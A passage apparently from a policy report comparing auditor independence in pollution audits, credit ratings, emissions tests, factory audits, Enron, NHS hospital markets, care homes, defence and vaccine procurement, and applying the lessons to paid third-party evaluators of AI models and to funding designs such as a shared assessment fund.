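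Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depended on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If there are back-checks but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. The higher fee alone is a less likely explanation, because taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

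A government that copied the central pool without the back-checks or random assignment might not get the same result. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Credit ratings and the effect of competition

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors rely on ratings, but the company that issues the bond usually pays for them. Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, while its rival Moody's had begun charging issuers several years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, and its ratings rose to match Moody's after it started charging issuers. Using the same bonds makes the comparison useful, but it covers only a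 single change at one agency.

More recent studies cited by Duflo and colleagues also suggest that agencies respond to what they could lose. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts for a larger F. Griffin and Tang studied complex mortgage-era securities and found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team dealing with new business.

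Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings became less accurate as competition from Fitch grew, although competition might be expected to help because investors could ignore an unreliable agency. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch became a serious third competitor, the other two agencies' ratings rose, matched investors' view of risk less closely, and became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

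In a 2009 draft, *Reputation and competition*, Becker and Milbourn interpreted the change as a weakening of reputation. An agency that expects large profits for many years has a lot to lose from a scandal, and a new rival reduces those profits. The rival also gives issuers another agency to hire, which raises k. However, Fitch did not enter markets at random, and Becker and Milbourn acknowledge several possible explanations.

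Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, warned his board in a confidential presentation in October 2007 that parts of the market awarded work to the agency that demanded the fewest safeguards for its top rating (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). Under those conditions, an agency with high standards loses customers even if everyone knows its ratings are better.

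A new AI developer would make evaluators more independent by giving them another possible client, which raises r. A new evaluator would have the opposite effect because developers would have another inspector to choose from, which may raise k. Donors who fund additional evaluators increase the amount of testing, but they could also make it easier for a developer to replace a strict evaluator.

### Car emissions tests

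New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to perform them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied a period when the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages couldn't compete on the price of the test, but they could attract drivers by making it easier to pass. A garage that did this would hope to profit from repairs and servicing, on which the owner of an ordinary car might spend thousands of dollars a year.

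The researchers used records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed because of the extra competitor. Owners whose car failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

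Two further comparisons make cheating a more likely explanation for the higher pass rate than an innocent cause, such as better mechanics in busy areas. Competition did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. It also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars built from 2001 onwards. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished its checks. The test allowed two unfinished checks in older cars but only one in newer ones, so this trick was harder to use on newer cars.

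The stricter limit is encouraging because a small technical change seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, though not necessarily all cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, using an older type of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. An additional one car in a hundred is small by comparison. The basic problem is that the customer wants a pass, and competition makes this somewhat worse.

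In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages. Following these audits and complaints from consumers, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. About 1.5 per cent of garages lost their licence that year, at least temporarily. That is a real risk for a garage, but each false pass increases it only slightly.

### Factory audits

Many international brands hire auditors to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, lock emergency exits or underpay their workers. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses this variation to study 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009.

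One study compared audits of the same factory at different times, to avoid confusing a lenient auditor with a well-run factory. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4 per cent fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Returning auditors may become friendly with the managers, or they may look for the same problems as last time and miss new ones.

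Nobody repeated these audits, so the lower violation counts don't prove that auditors missed or hid anything. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and a brand that made the factory pay might also have asked for a less thorough audit. The decision was not random, though the researchers found no sign in interviews that it depended on how many violations a factory had.

The effect of payment is much smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat, probably because the brand usually kept control of other parts of the arrangement. If a brand chooses the auditing company and reads its reports, a factory that pays for the audit can't easily replace a strict auditor, and k stays low. These results suggest that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays.

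A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses found about one more violation per audit, a larger difference than the one associated with payment. Some apparent leniency may therefore be lack of skill, which changing who pays wouldn't fix.

Pressure on auditors can be direct. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they had been asked to delete findings, or to report serious ones orally or in separate emails so that they wouldn't appear in the audit. The organisation also cites a 2021 analysis of a supplier to 70 global brands, which found that brands made the factory pay the auditors in nearly half of the cases.

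A bad audit may come to light only after a disaster. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues report that a fire there killed hundreds of workers weeks later. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard prohibited, had trapped some of them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Companies that sell shares to the public must pay an outside accountant to audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $52 million, of which $27 million was for services other than auditing.

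Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but most of Andersen's clients and staff had left long before.

The condition for truthful reporting seems to predict that Andersen would have been honest. Even if all $52 million had been profit, R would have needed to exceed only about $2.1 billion, with k at 0.4, r at zero, s at 0.1 and δ at 0.9. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year. If a tenth of that was profit, the business was worth about $9 billion on the same assumptions, so the firm risked far more than it could gain by pleasing Enron.

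One explanation is that the partners who worked on Enron's accounts made the decision, rather than the firm as a whole. They stood to lose their most important client, while partners in other offices and countries would bear much of the loss from a scandal. Another is that the Enron partners thought discovery very unlikely. If s was 0.01 instead of 0.1, R had to exceed about $21 billion. Both explanations would apply to an AI evaluator that let one team depend on one developer, even if the organisation had many other sources of income.

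Enron's collapse is a single case, and two studies found no evidence that auditors generally go easier on clients that pay them more. Reynolds and Francis (2000) examined individual offices of the five largest audit firms and found that they reported more cautiously on clients that provided more of the office's income, perhaps because a mistake there would do more damage to the firm's reputation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial trouble, whose auditors have to decide whether to warn that the company may not survive. Auditors who earned more from selling the company other services were no less likely to give the warning.

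These auditors had strong reasons to be careful, because investors can sue an auditor after a company fails, and bankruptcy is hard to hide. The studies also judge auditors by public warnings and accounting figures, since researchers can't repeat thousands of audits as the engineering colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat. The studies could therefore miss favours that never affected those measures.

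After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a private non-profit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and set fines. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, recommended also requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not do so. The reforms therefore raised s and R and reduced the profit from keeping a client happy, but companies still paid their own auditors.

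Duflo and colleagues think that auditors with few competitors have better reasons to protect their reputations, even when the audited company hires them. But they add that, judging by recent American history, this incentive isn't enough without regulation. They also found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Some plants evidently valued an honest auditor, but too few to make the ordinary system reliable.

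### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluators have very few potential clients, so losing a developer would be harder to make up for than losing a client in any of these industries. A garage loses little revenue when one driver goes elsewhere, and even Enron's fees were well under 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue. An evaluator of unreleased models might get a quarter of its work from one developer. Donations make it less dependent on fees, but it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

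For well-known evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, k may be low, because a developer gains credibility by working with them. Their staff could also care more about preventing harm than about the next contract. The studies of audited industries mostly concern profit-seeking firms, so they could overstate how often such people would misreport. A new evaluator with no reputation and one paying customer would be more like the garages.

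False or careless reports are also hard to detect. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment about ten days later. To repeat an evaluation of an unreleased model, a second team would need the same version, the same tools and the developer's consent. Even then, it might get a different result because it wrote better prompts or allowed more computing time. If users discover a dangerous capability a year later, the evaluator could have been dishonest, but it is equally possible that nobody knew how to elicit the capability at the time.

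This uncertainty makes punishment less useful. If outsiders can't tell an honest mistake from a lenient report, a heavy penalty for missed dangers would also punish honest evaluators, and some might refuse the most difficult work. A light penalty would leave R too small. With s at 2 per cent and no way to replace the client, the loss in the invented example would have to be $200 million, nearly three times what donors recently committed to METR over six months.

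AI evaluation also has no agreed standard for passing. The particulate limit in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and garages in New York had a fixed list of reasons to fail a car. Developers and evaluators haven't agreed on how much deception in a test makes a model unsafe, or how many hours of unsuccessful attempts show that it can't help make a weapon. The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work but doesn't set these thresholds.

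An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to protect a client had to report a false number, which a back-check could expose. An AI evaluator could protect a client by running a shorter test or describing a worrying result in milder words, and a second evaluator might find no false statement in the report.

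## What quasi-markets and public procurement show about dominant purchasers

Governments buy hospital treatment, care-home places, weapons and vaccines, often as the largest customer and sometimes as the only one. Their suppliers, like AI evaluators, can save money by skimping on work that contracts don't describe and inspectors don't measure. But a public purchaser is supposed to buy on behalf of the people who use the service, while a developer that commissions a test of its own model has a stake in the result. The public sector's experience therefore applies more directly to training data, which the developer uses itself, than to safety evaluations.

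### Conditions for a working quasi-market

Until 1991, local health authorities in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) received tax money for hospital care and also ran the hospitals. The Conservative government then made the authorities purchasers of care for the people in their area and turned hospitals into separate public bodies, called NHS trusts, that competed for contracts. This made hospital care a quasi-market, in which the state still pays but providers compete for its contracts or for the users whose care it funds.

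*The theory of quasi-markets* (Bartlett and Le Grand, 1993) sets out conditions for a quasi-market to work well. It should have many purchasers as well as many providers. Both sides need accurate, independent information, or providers can exploit what purchasers don't know. Writing and monitoring contracts shouldn't cost more than competition saves. Providers should respond to financial incentives, and purchasers should respond to users' interests. Providers should also have no reason for cream-skimming, or selecting the users who are cheapest to serve.

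Suppose a hospital receives £6,000 for every hip replacement. It gains £1,000 on a fit 60-year-old who costs £5,000 to treat and loses £3,000 on a frail 85-year-old who costs £9,000, so it can improve its finances by sending frail patients elsewhere. An evaluator paid a flat fee per model would have a similar incentive to prefer developers with tidy records and risks it already has a test for.

The market for training data meets the condition on motives fairly well, but it has few large purchasers. A safety evaluation that a developer commissions for the public meets neither condition, and the public can't easily judge its quality. Le Grand (2011) argues in *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services* that the benefits of quasi-markets in practice depend on such conditions. England has tried two versions of a hospital market that met these conditions to different degrees.

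| | 1991–97 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated, under loosely enforced rules | Set nationally for each type of treatment |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authority or budget-holding family doctor | Patient, with a family doctor's advice |
| Public information on quality | Very little | Waiting times, death rates and infection rates, from 2007 |
| Surpluses | Hospitals could not keep them | High-performing hospitals could keep them |

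### When hospitals competed on price

In the 1990s, purchasers could compare prices much more easily than quality. The government published no hospital death rates until 1999. Some family doctors held their own budgets for certain treatments and could invest any savings in their practices, so they had a reason to look for cheaper hospitals.

Competition can lower quality under these conditions. If one hospital charges £1,900 for a hernia operation and another charges £2,000, a purchaser sees the £100 difference but may not see that the cheaper hospital has fewer nurses at night. The more easily purchasers can switch, the more business the better-staffed hospital loses. Competition would raise quality only if purchasers responded more strongly to quality than to price.

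*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) tested this with newly published death rates for heart-attack patients. Heart attacks are common and often fatal, and good care improves survival. Ambulances usually take these patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so hospitals have little chance to select the healthier ones. The paper compared 202 hospital trusts, using travel times to measure how many competitors each one had.

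Hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates among heart-attack patients. The rate was about nine deaths per 1,000 patients higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile of competition than at one at the 25th, a difference of roughly a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals. The comparison adjusted for patients' age and sex, local unemployment and hospital type, but areas with many hospitals are often poor inner cities, and some differences in patients' health may have remained. The pattern also reversed in the neighbourhoods with the most hospitals within reach.

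A later study, *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), followed hospitals over time. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down in 1996 and discouraged it after 1997. The study found that the gap in death rates between more and less competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. A fixed difference between cities and the countryside can't explain a gap that changes with policy. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives that new medical technology saved.

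*Competition and quality*, the published version by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, reports that waiting times fell in the same competitive areas. Purchasers could observe waiting times, and hospitals seem to have shortened them in ways that worsened care nobody was measuring, as the multitask model of bonuses predicts. Overall quality might even have risen if hospitals moved effort from emergencies to planned operations and performed those operations better.

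Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, review research that followed purchasers and hospitals directly, including an evaluation by Le Grand and colleagues. It found little measurable effect, which they attributed to weak incentives and strong constraints. But that kind of research could easily miss a rise in deaths that the purchasers themselves could not see.

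Evaluators competing for a developer's contract could follow the same pattern, because fees and delivery dates are as easy to compare as waiting times, while missed dangers are harder to compare. Competition would then make evaluations cheaper and faster, but probably less thorough. A developer that tests the training data it buys, however, is better informed than a 1990s health authority was.

### When patients chose and prices were fixed

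From January 2006, family doctors in England had to offer patients who needed a planned operation a choice of at least four or five hospitals. Around the same time, the government phased in fixed prices for each type of treatment, adjusted for factors such as the severity of the patient's condition and local wages. A hospital could no longer attract patients by charging less, but it gained from attracting them with better or faster care if the price was higher than the cost of treating one more patient.

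*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compares 162 hospitals before and after the change. It uses a difference-in-differences design to test whether death rates changed more at hospitals with many competitors than at those with few. Anything that affected all hospitals equally, such as a new national guideline, cancels out in this comparison.

The researchers measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of hospitals' squared market shares. The index is 1 if everyone in an area uses the same hospital and 0.25 if four hospitals have equal shares. A good hospital attracts patients from far away, which changes the market shares, so an index based on actual patients would partly measure quality. To avoid this, they predicted where patients would go from characteristics that did not depend on hospital quality.

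A 10 per cent higher index raised the heart-attack death rate by 2.46 per cent, or about three more deaths per 1,000 patients at the average death rate of 13.2 per cent. Before the reform, death rates were higher in areas with more competition, and afterwards they were lower. Hospitals with better records also gained more patients, and more people travelled past their nearest hospital. The researchers found no increase in costs.

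Heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published study. The study valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year, using $100,000 for each year of life. That implies about 4,800 years of life, the figure Bevan and Skellern also report.

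Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, reached a similar conclusion from individual patient records. After 2006, heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas, a result that held under several measures of competition.

### The dispute over what caused the improvement

These findings appeared while the British government was proposing to extend competition in the NHS, and the argument over them became bitter. Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011) criticised the research in a Lancet article titled *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*. The researchers replied in detail and accused their critics of ideological opposition to competition. Le Grand defended the research and argued that quasi-markets with fixed prices perform better than the alternatives.

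One objection is that a national programme had also been improving the treatment of heart disease since 2000. If it helped city hospitals more than rural ones, the improvement attributed to competition could have come from the programme. Gaynor and colleagues tested this in two ways, as Bevan and Skellern explain. They removed heart-attack deaths from the count and still found that competition lowered the death rate. They also allowed for each area's use of the new treatments, which made the estimated effect of competition larger. The use of clot-dissolving drugs had increased mainly in the countryside, where there was little competition, and this had hidden part of competition's effect.

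Heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital, so it is unclear why they should benefit from competition for people who need new hips. The researchers assume that a hospital competing for planned operations improves its management generally. Bevan and Skellern consider it equally plausible that managers would concentrate on planned operations and neglect emergencies. They read the findings mainly as evidence that patient choice did not harm other services. They also compared hospitals' overall death rates with patients' own reports of how much hernia and hip operations had helped them, and found no significant relationship, so a hospital's death rate is a poor guide to the quality of its hip surgery.

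Bloom and colleagues, whose work Bevan and Skellern also review, offer some support for the idea that competition improves hospitals by improving their management. Governments are reluctant to shut hospitals where an election is likely to be close, so these areas tend to have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. Bloom and colleagues used this variation to estimate that one additional competitor improved a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and reduced heart-attack deaths by 9.5 per cent. But being safe from closure may also improve a hospital's management, because staff can plan ahead.

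Longer records weakened the original result. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) followed patients from 2002 to 2010 and allowed the risks associated with age and illness to change after the reform. Choice reduced the death rate after hip fractures by 0.62 percentage points, against an average of 3.5 per cent. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes also fell more where there was more competition, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

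The evidence is worse for the operations that patients actually chose. Gravelle, Siciliani and Moscelli (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the reform, public hospitals with more competitors provided lower-quality hip and knee replacements and had longer waits. They found no clear effect on heart bypasses. Their explanation, as reported in the systematic review *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, is that the fixed prices left hospitals with larger losses on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses. But Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, conclude that the reform saved lives among bypass patients.

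Fixing the price protects quality only if the price is high enough. If a hip replacement costs £500 more than the fixed price, a hospital loses £500 on every patient its good reputation attracts. Similarly, a developer that paid a standard rate for medical rubrics could encourage suppliers to compete on accuracy, but if the rate didn't cover a specialist's time, the best suppliers would avoid the difficult subjects.

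The same reform would be much riskier for safety evaluations. Patients choose a hospital for their own treatment, so most have a strong reason to choose a good one. If developers chose among evaluators at a fixed fee, evaluators could still compete by being quick or lenient, as New York's garages did when the state fixed the price of an emissions test. It matters more who chooses the supplier when suppliers can't compete on price.

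### Quality that a contract can't specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how a government that contracts out a service can lower its quality even when the contractor does everything the contract requires. The main example is prisons. A contract can specify the size of cells and the number of guards, but it can't describe every way a badly trained guard might mistreat a prisoner.

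In their model, a prison's manager can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality, and the contract can specify neither. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but does harm worth b(e) to quality. An extra pound of effort is worth making for society until the saving, minus the harm, has fallen to one pound. A private contractor keeps the saving and doesn't bear the harm, so it continues for longer:

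society: c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

contractor: c′(e) = 1

The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality, because it has to renegotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and in the model it receives only half of the improvement's value. A manager employed by the government has even weaker incentives, because the government must approve any change and could carry out part of the idea without the manager. But the manager can't make harmful cost cuts without permission.

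Suppose, using invented figures in thousands of pounds, that spending e on cutting costs saves 20√e, and spending i on quality produces improvements worth 20√i. The contractor spends 100 on cutting costs, which saves 200, and 25 on quality, which produces improvements worth 100. A government employee receives a quarter of the net benefit of any change, and so does much less of both.

| Harm to quality for each £1 saved (invented numbers) | Net benefit with a contractor | Net benefit with a government employee |
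|---|---|---|
| 25p | 125 | 68 |
| 75p | 25 | 46 |

The contractor's stronger incentives are worth having when cutting costs does little harm. But if each pound saved does 75p of harm, the contractor saves 200, causes harm of 150 and spends 100 on the effort, a net loss of 50 before counting its improvements. Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should be most reluctant to contract out services where innovation matters little and savings can seriously damage quality. They think prisons fit this description, since private operators have saved money largely on guards' pay and prisoners can't leave for a better provider.

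An evaluator on a fixed fee is in the contractor's position. It can save money by running fewer attempts on each task, using less experienced staff or stopping when the first results look reassuring, and still deliver the promised report. When an evaluation is meant to reassure the public, the saving, c(e), is easy to see in the evaluator's accounts, but the loss of quality, b(e), may stay hidden for years.

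The model's remedy doesn't apply to AI safety testing. Bringing prisons under government management helps because the government, which represents the public in the model, can refuse harmful cost cuts. If a developer brings its safety tests in-house, the power to refuse such cuts goes to the company that benefits from a quick result. In-house work makes more sense for training data, because the developer's own AI system will be worse if its staff cut corners.

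### Care homes and the fees councils pay

Most British care homes belong to private companies and charities, but councils pay for many of the residents. In some areas a council is by far the largest customer. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, examined the consequences in its *Care homes market study* (2017). It found that self-funding residents paid 41 per cent more, on average, than councils did for places in the same homes.

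Homes that relied mainly on councils received fees as much as 10 per cent below the full cost of care. The regulator estimated the shortfall at £200 million to £300 million a year. These homes could stay open because the fees usually covered their running costs, such as staff and food. The fees did not cover the full cost of replacing or modernising the buildings.

Suppose a care home spends £550 a week on each resident and needs another £100 a week per resident to pay for the building. The council pays £600. The home does better to keep a room open than to close it, because the fee leaves £50 a week towards a building it already owns. But nobody would build a new home for that fee, which is £50 below the full cost. If residents who pay for themselves are charged 41 per cent more than the council, or £846, they have to make up about a fifth of the residents for the home to cover its full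 costs.

Consistent with this arithmetic, the regulator found that companies were building new homes mainly for people who could pay for themselves, and that uncertainty about future council fees discouraged investment in places for everyone else. A purchaser can therefore pay too little for years without losing many existing suppliers, but supply falls later, when old homes close and nobody replaces them.

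The 41 per cent gap doesn't prove that low council fees caused the high private ones. Homes have reason to charge private residents as much as they will pay, whatever the council does. Low council fees could still raise private fees indirectly, if they cause homes to close and leave fewer rooms. Either way, to stay in business, homes that depend on councils need some private residents, and poorer areas have fewer people who pay privately.

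Forder and Allan (2014), in *The impact of competition on quality and prices in the English care homes market*, studied about 10,000 homes. They found that more competition reduced both prices and quality, and that quality seemed to fall because prices did. The care homes market resembles the 1990s hospital market more than the one after 2006, because homes negotiate their fees with a large purchaser that can't see everything it is buying.

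Low fees persisted after the regulator's report. *The adult social care market in England* (National Audit Office, 2021) reported the health department's assessment that most councils were paying less than a sustainable rate for older people's care-home places. The government later planned to let more self-funding residents ask their council to arrange a place at its lower rate. This would have helped those residents but removed income that many homes relied on. The government postponed the plan in 2022, and the next government dropped it in 2024.

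An AI developer could misread its suppliers in the same way. A start-up that keeps supplying environments at a low price may be relying on investors to cover its losses, and a non-profit evaluator usually relies on donors.

The comparison has limits. Councils have a legal duty to arrange care for people who qualify, and their budgets depend partly on central government, so they may pay too little because they have no more money. A large developer can more easily afford to pay the full cost. Low fees would also take longer to close care homes than to drive away doctors who grade answers, because care home owners can't use their buildings for much else.

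### Weapons makers with one main customer

The American government is the only domestic buyer of fighter jets, and defence companies need its permission to sell advanced weapons abroad. They therefore had few other customers when military budgets fell after the Cold War. In 1993, William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told leading executives at a dinner that the Pentagon expected many of their companies to disappear, and a wave of mergers followed.

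*State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (Department of Defense, 2022) reports that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five by the time of the report, and the number of companies supplying tactical missiles fell from 13 to three. The department, as the single buyer, had helped reduce the number of sellers it could choose from while trying to save money.

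Mergers among suppliers may not raise prices when the buyer is powerful. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) examines the defense-industry mergers of the 1990s. Where the mergers increased concentration, the Pentagon awarded more contracts without competition or after a single bid. It also used fewer fixed-price contracts and more cost-plus contracts, which pay the contractor's costs and a fee on top. But Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in the cost of major weapons, and they infer that the government's buyer power kept the merged companies from charging more.

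That power depends on knowing suppliers' costs. American law generally lets the Pentagon demand cost data for large contracts without competition, but smaller purchases often fall outside this rule. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, the only source of many of them, and found excessive profits on 46. TransDigm later refunded $16.1 million. The Pentagon, the world's largest buyer of weapons, had overpaid because it could not buy the parts elsewhere or see what they cost to make.

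A developer that uses its buyer power too aggressively could end up in the same position with training environments. Anthropic reportedly supports more than a dozen suppliers, which looks like a precaution against this, though it also lowers prices now. The defence industry's history suggests that such a buyer should consider both today's price and how many suppliers will remain after the next fall in orders.

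Consolidation is more worrying in safety evaluation than in defense because the buyer depends less on its suppliers. The Pentagon needs its missiles to work, so it suffers if the last competent supplier closes. If the last outside evaluator with expertise in biology closed, an AI developer would lose some credibility but could still launch on schedule.

### Vaccine makers and promised demand

A vaccine factory costs almost as much to run at half capacity as at full capacity, so its owner cares about how many doses it sells as well as the price. Since the 1990s, the American government has bought around half of the country's childhood vaccines at a discount, for children who might otherwise go without. Several manufacturers have left the market over the decades, and in the early 2000s the country ran short of eight of its eleven routine childhood vaccines.

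Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, studied when manufacturers stopped making particular vaccines. They found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to these exits, but found no significant effect of government purchasing on them. They suggest that government purchasing lowers the price but increases the number of doses sold, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

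Suppose a factory costs $100 million a year, and each dose costs another $2 to make. If private customers buy 5 million doses a year at $22, sales just cover costs. If the government's programme doubles the number of doses and lowers the price to $12, sales still just cover costs. At $10, the factory loses $20 million a year and eventually closes. The government may not know whether its price covers costs, particularly when manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate them.

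Purchasers can also create capacity that would not otherwise exist. Pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis, kills many young children in poor countries. Companies hesitated to build vaccine factories to supply these countries, partly because they feared hold-up by a powerful buyer once a factory was built.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidize pneumococcal vaccines for developing countries. Manufacturers agreed to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, they received an extra $3.50 for each of their early doses. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised 20 million of them could receive a tenth of the money. That was $150 million, enough for the extra payment on about 43 million doses.

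*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the pneumococcal vaccine programme had immunised more than 150 million children. Coverage in the poor countries caught up with the global rate years sooner than it did for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. This compares only two vaccines, and companies had already developed the pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries. The programme is therefore better evidence that a promise to buy can fund production capacity than that it can lead to an invention.

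Training-data suppliers could benefit from a similar promise. If a developer guaranteed a year of orders, a start-up could more safely hire specialists or build an environment around the developer's tools. The developer might get a lower price in return, since the supplier would no longer need to charge for the risk of cancellation. People like Katya, whose Mercor project ended within days, would also benefit if the supplier passed some of that security on to them.

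Guaranteeing an evaluator a set number of assessments would make it harder for the developer to punish a harsh report before the contract ended. But the contract would have to define what counts as a completed assessment. The pneumococcal programme paid only for vaccines that an independent committee judged to meet a published technical standard. AI evaluation has no such standard, so an evaluator contracted for twelve assessments a year could do shallow work and still be paid in full.

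## Ways to separate the payer from the evaluated company

A developer that hires an evaluator can choose it, pay it, limit its work, read the report first and decide not to hire it again. A reform can remove one of these powers and leave the rest. The Gujarat experiment stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, but most proposals for AI would leave developers with more control than that.

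Some proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against safety outcomes. Others give the developer's powers to a shared fund, a regulator, an insurer or a government institute. Several proposals leave details open, so the entries for assignment and insurance describe the simplest version.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who receives the report | Who can dismiss |
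|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Fund, which approves the methods | Left open | Fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer, at a fixed fee | Regulator | Regulator and developer | Regulator |
| Licensed IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Law sets the outcome, IVO the methods | Government and developer together, in the federal bill | Developer; government can revoke the licence |
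| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer, but the developer can change insurers |
| Government testing or purchasing | Government | Taxpayers | Government, within the access it gets | Government, often also the developer | Government, but the developer may refuse access |
| Developer-paid audit with oversight | Developer, from accredited auditors | Developer | Common standards, which the auditor can extend | Board in full, public with redactions | Developer; oversight body can revoke accreditation |

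### A shared fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose and pay the assessors, and approve their methods. Assessors would move to another company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

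Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, about what large listed American companies pay for their financial audits.

If developers pay into a shared fund that pays the evaluators, an evaluator that criticises one developer doesn't lose that developer's fee, but the fund might lose the developer's contribution. If four developers pay $30 million each and one leaves in protest, the fund loses a quarter of its budget, and its managers may steer the next evaluator towards a subject less likely to upset a developer. A law that made contributions compulsory would remove this threat. The same law could require developers to give the fund's evaluators access.

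A compulsory fund would have at least as much power over evaluators as a dominant donor. It could underpay them even though it would have no product launch to protect. British councils had no stake in bad care, yet they paid many care homes less than the full cost. Two or three funds with separate managers would give evaluators an alternative, though some administration would be duplicated.

A fund would also face the shortage of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI. If 300 people each cost $300,000 a year, the total is $90 million. With a supply elasticity of one, doubling their number to 600 would double the cost of each to $600,000 and raise the total to $360 million. A third of the extra $270 million would go to the 300 people already doing the work. Supply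 would probably respond more over several years, especially if a fund with a steady income paid for training and offered long contracts.

### Dividing a levy among developers

Suppose a government sets the fund's budget at $120 million a year and has to decide how to divide the bill among four developers, an average of $30 million each. One of them, Developer C, has trained powerful models but doesn't yet sell much.

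| Developer (invented numbers) | Revenue | Share of computing power used | Levy by revenue | Levy by computing |
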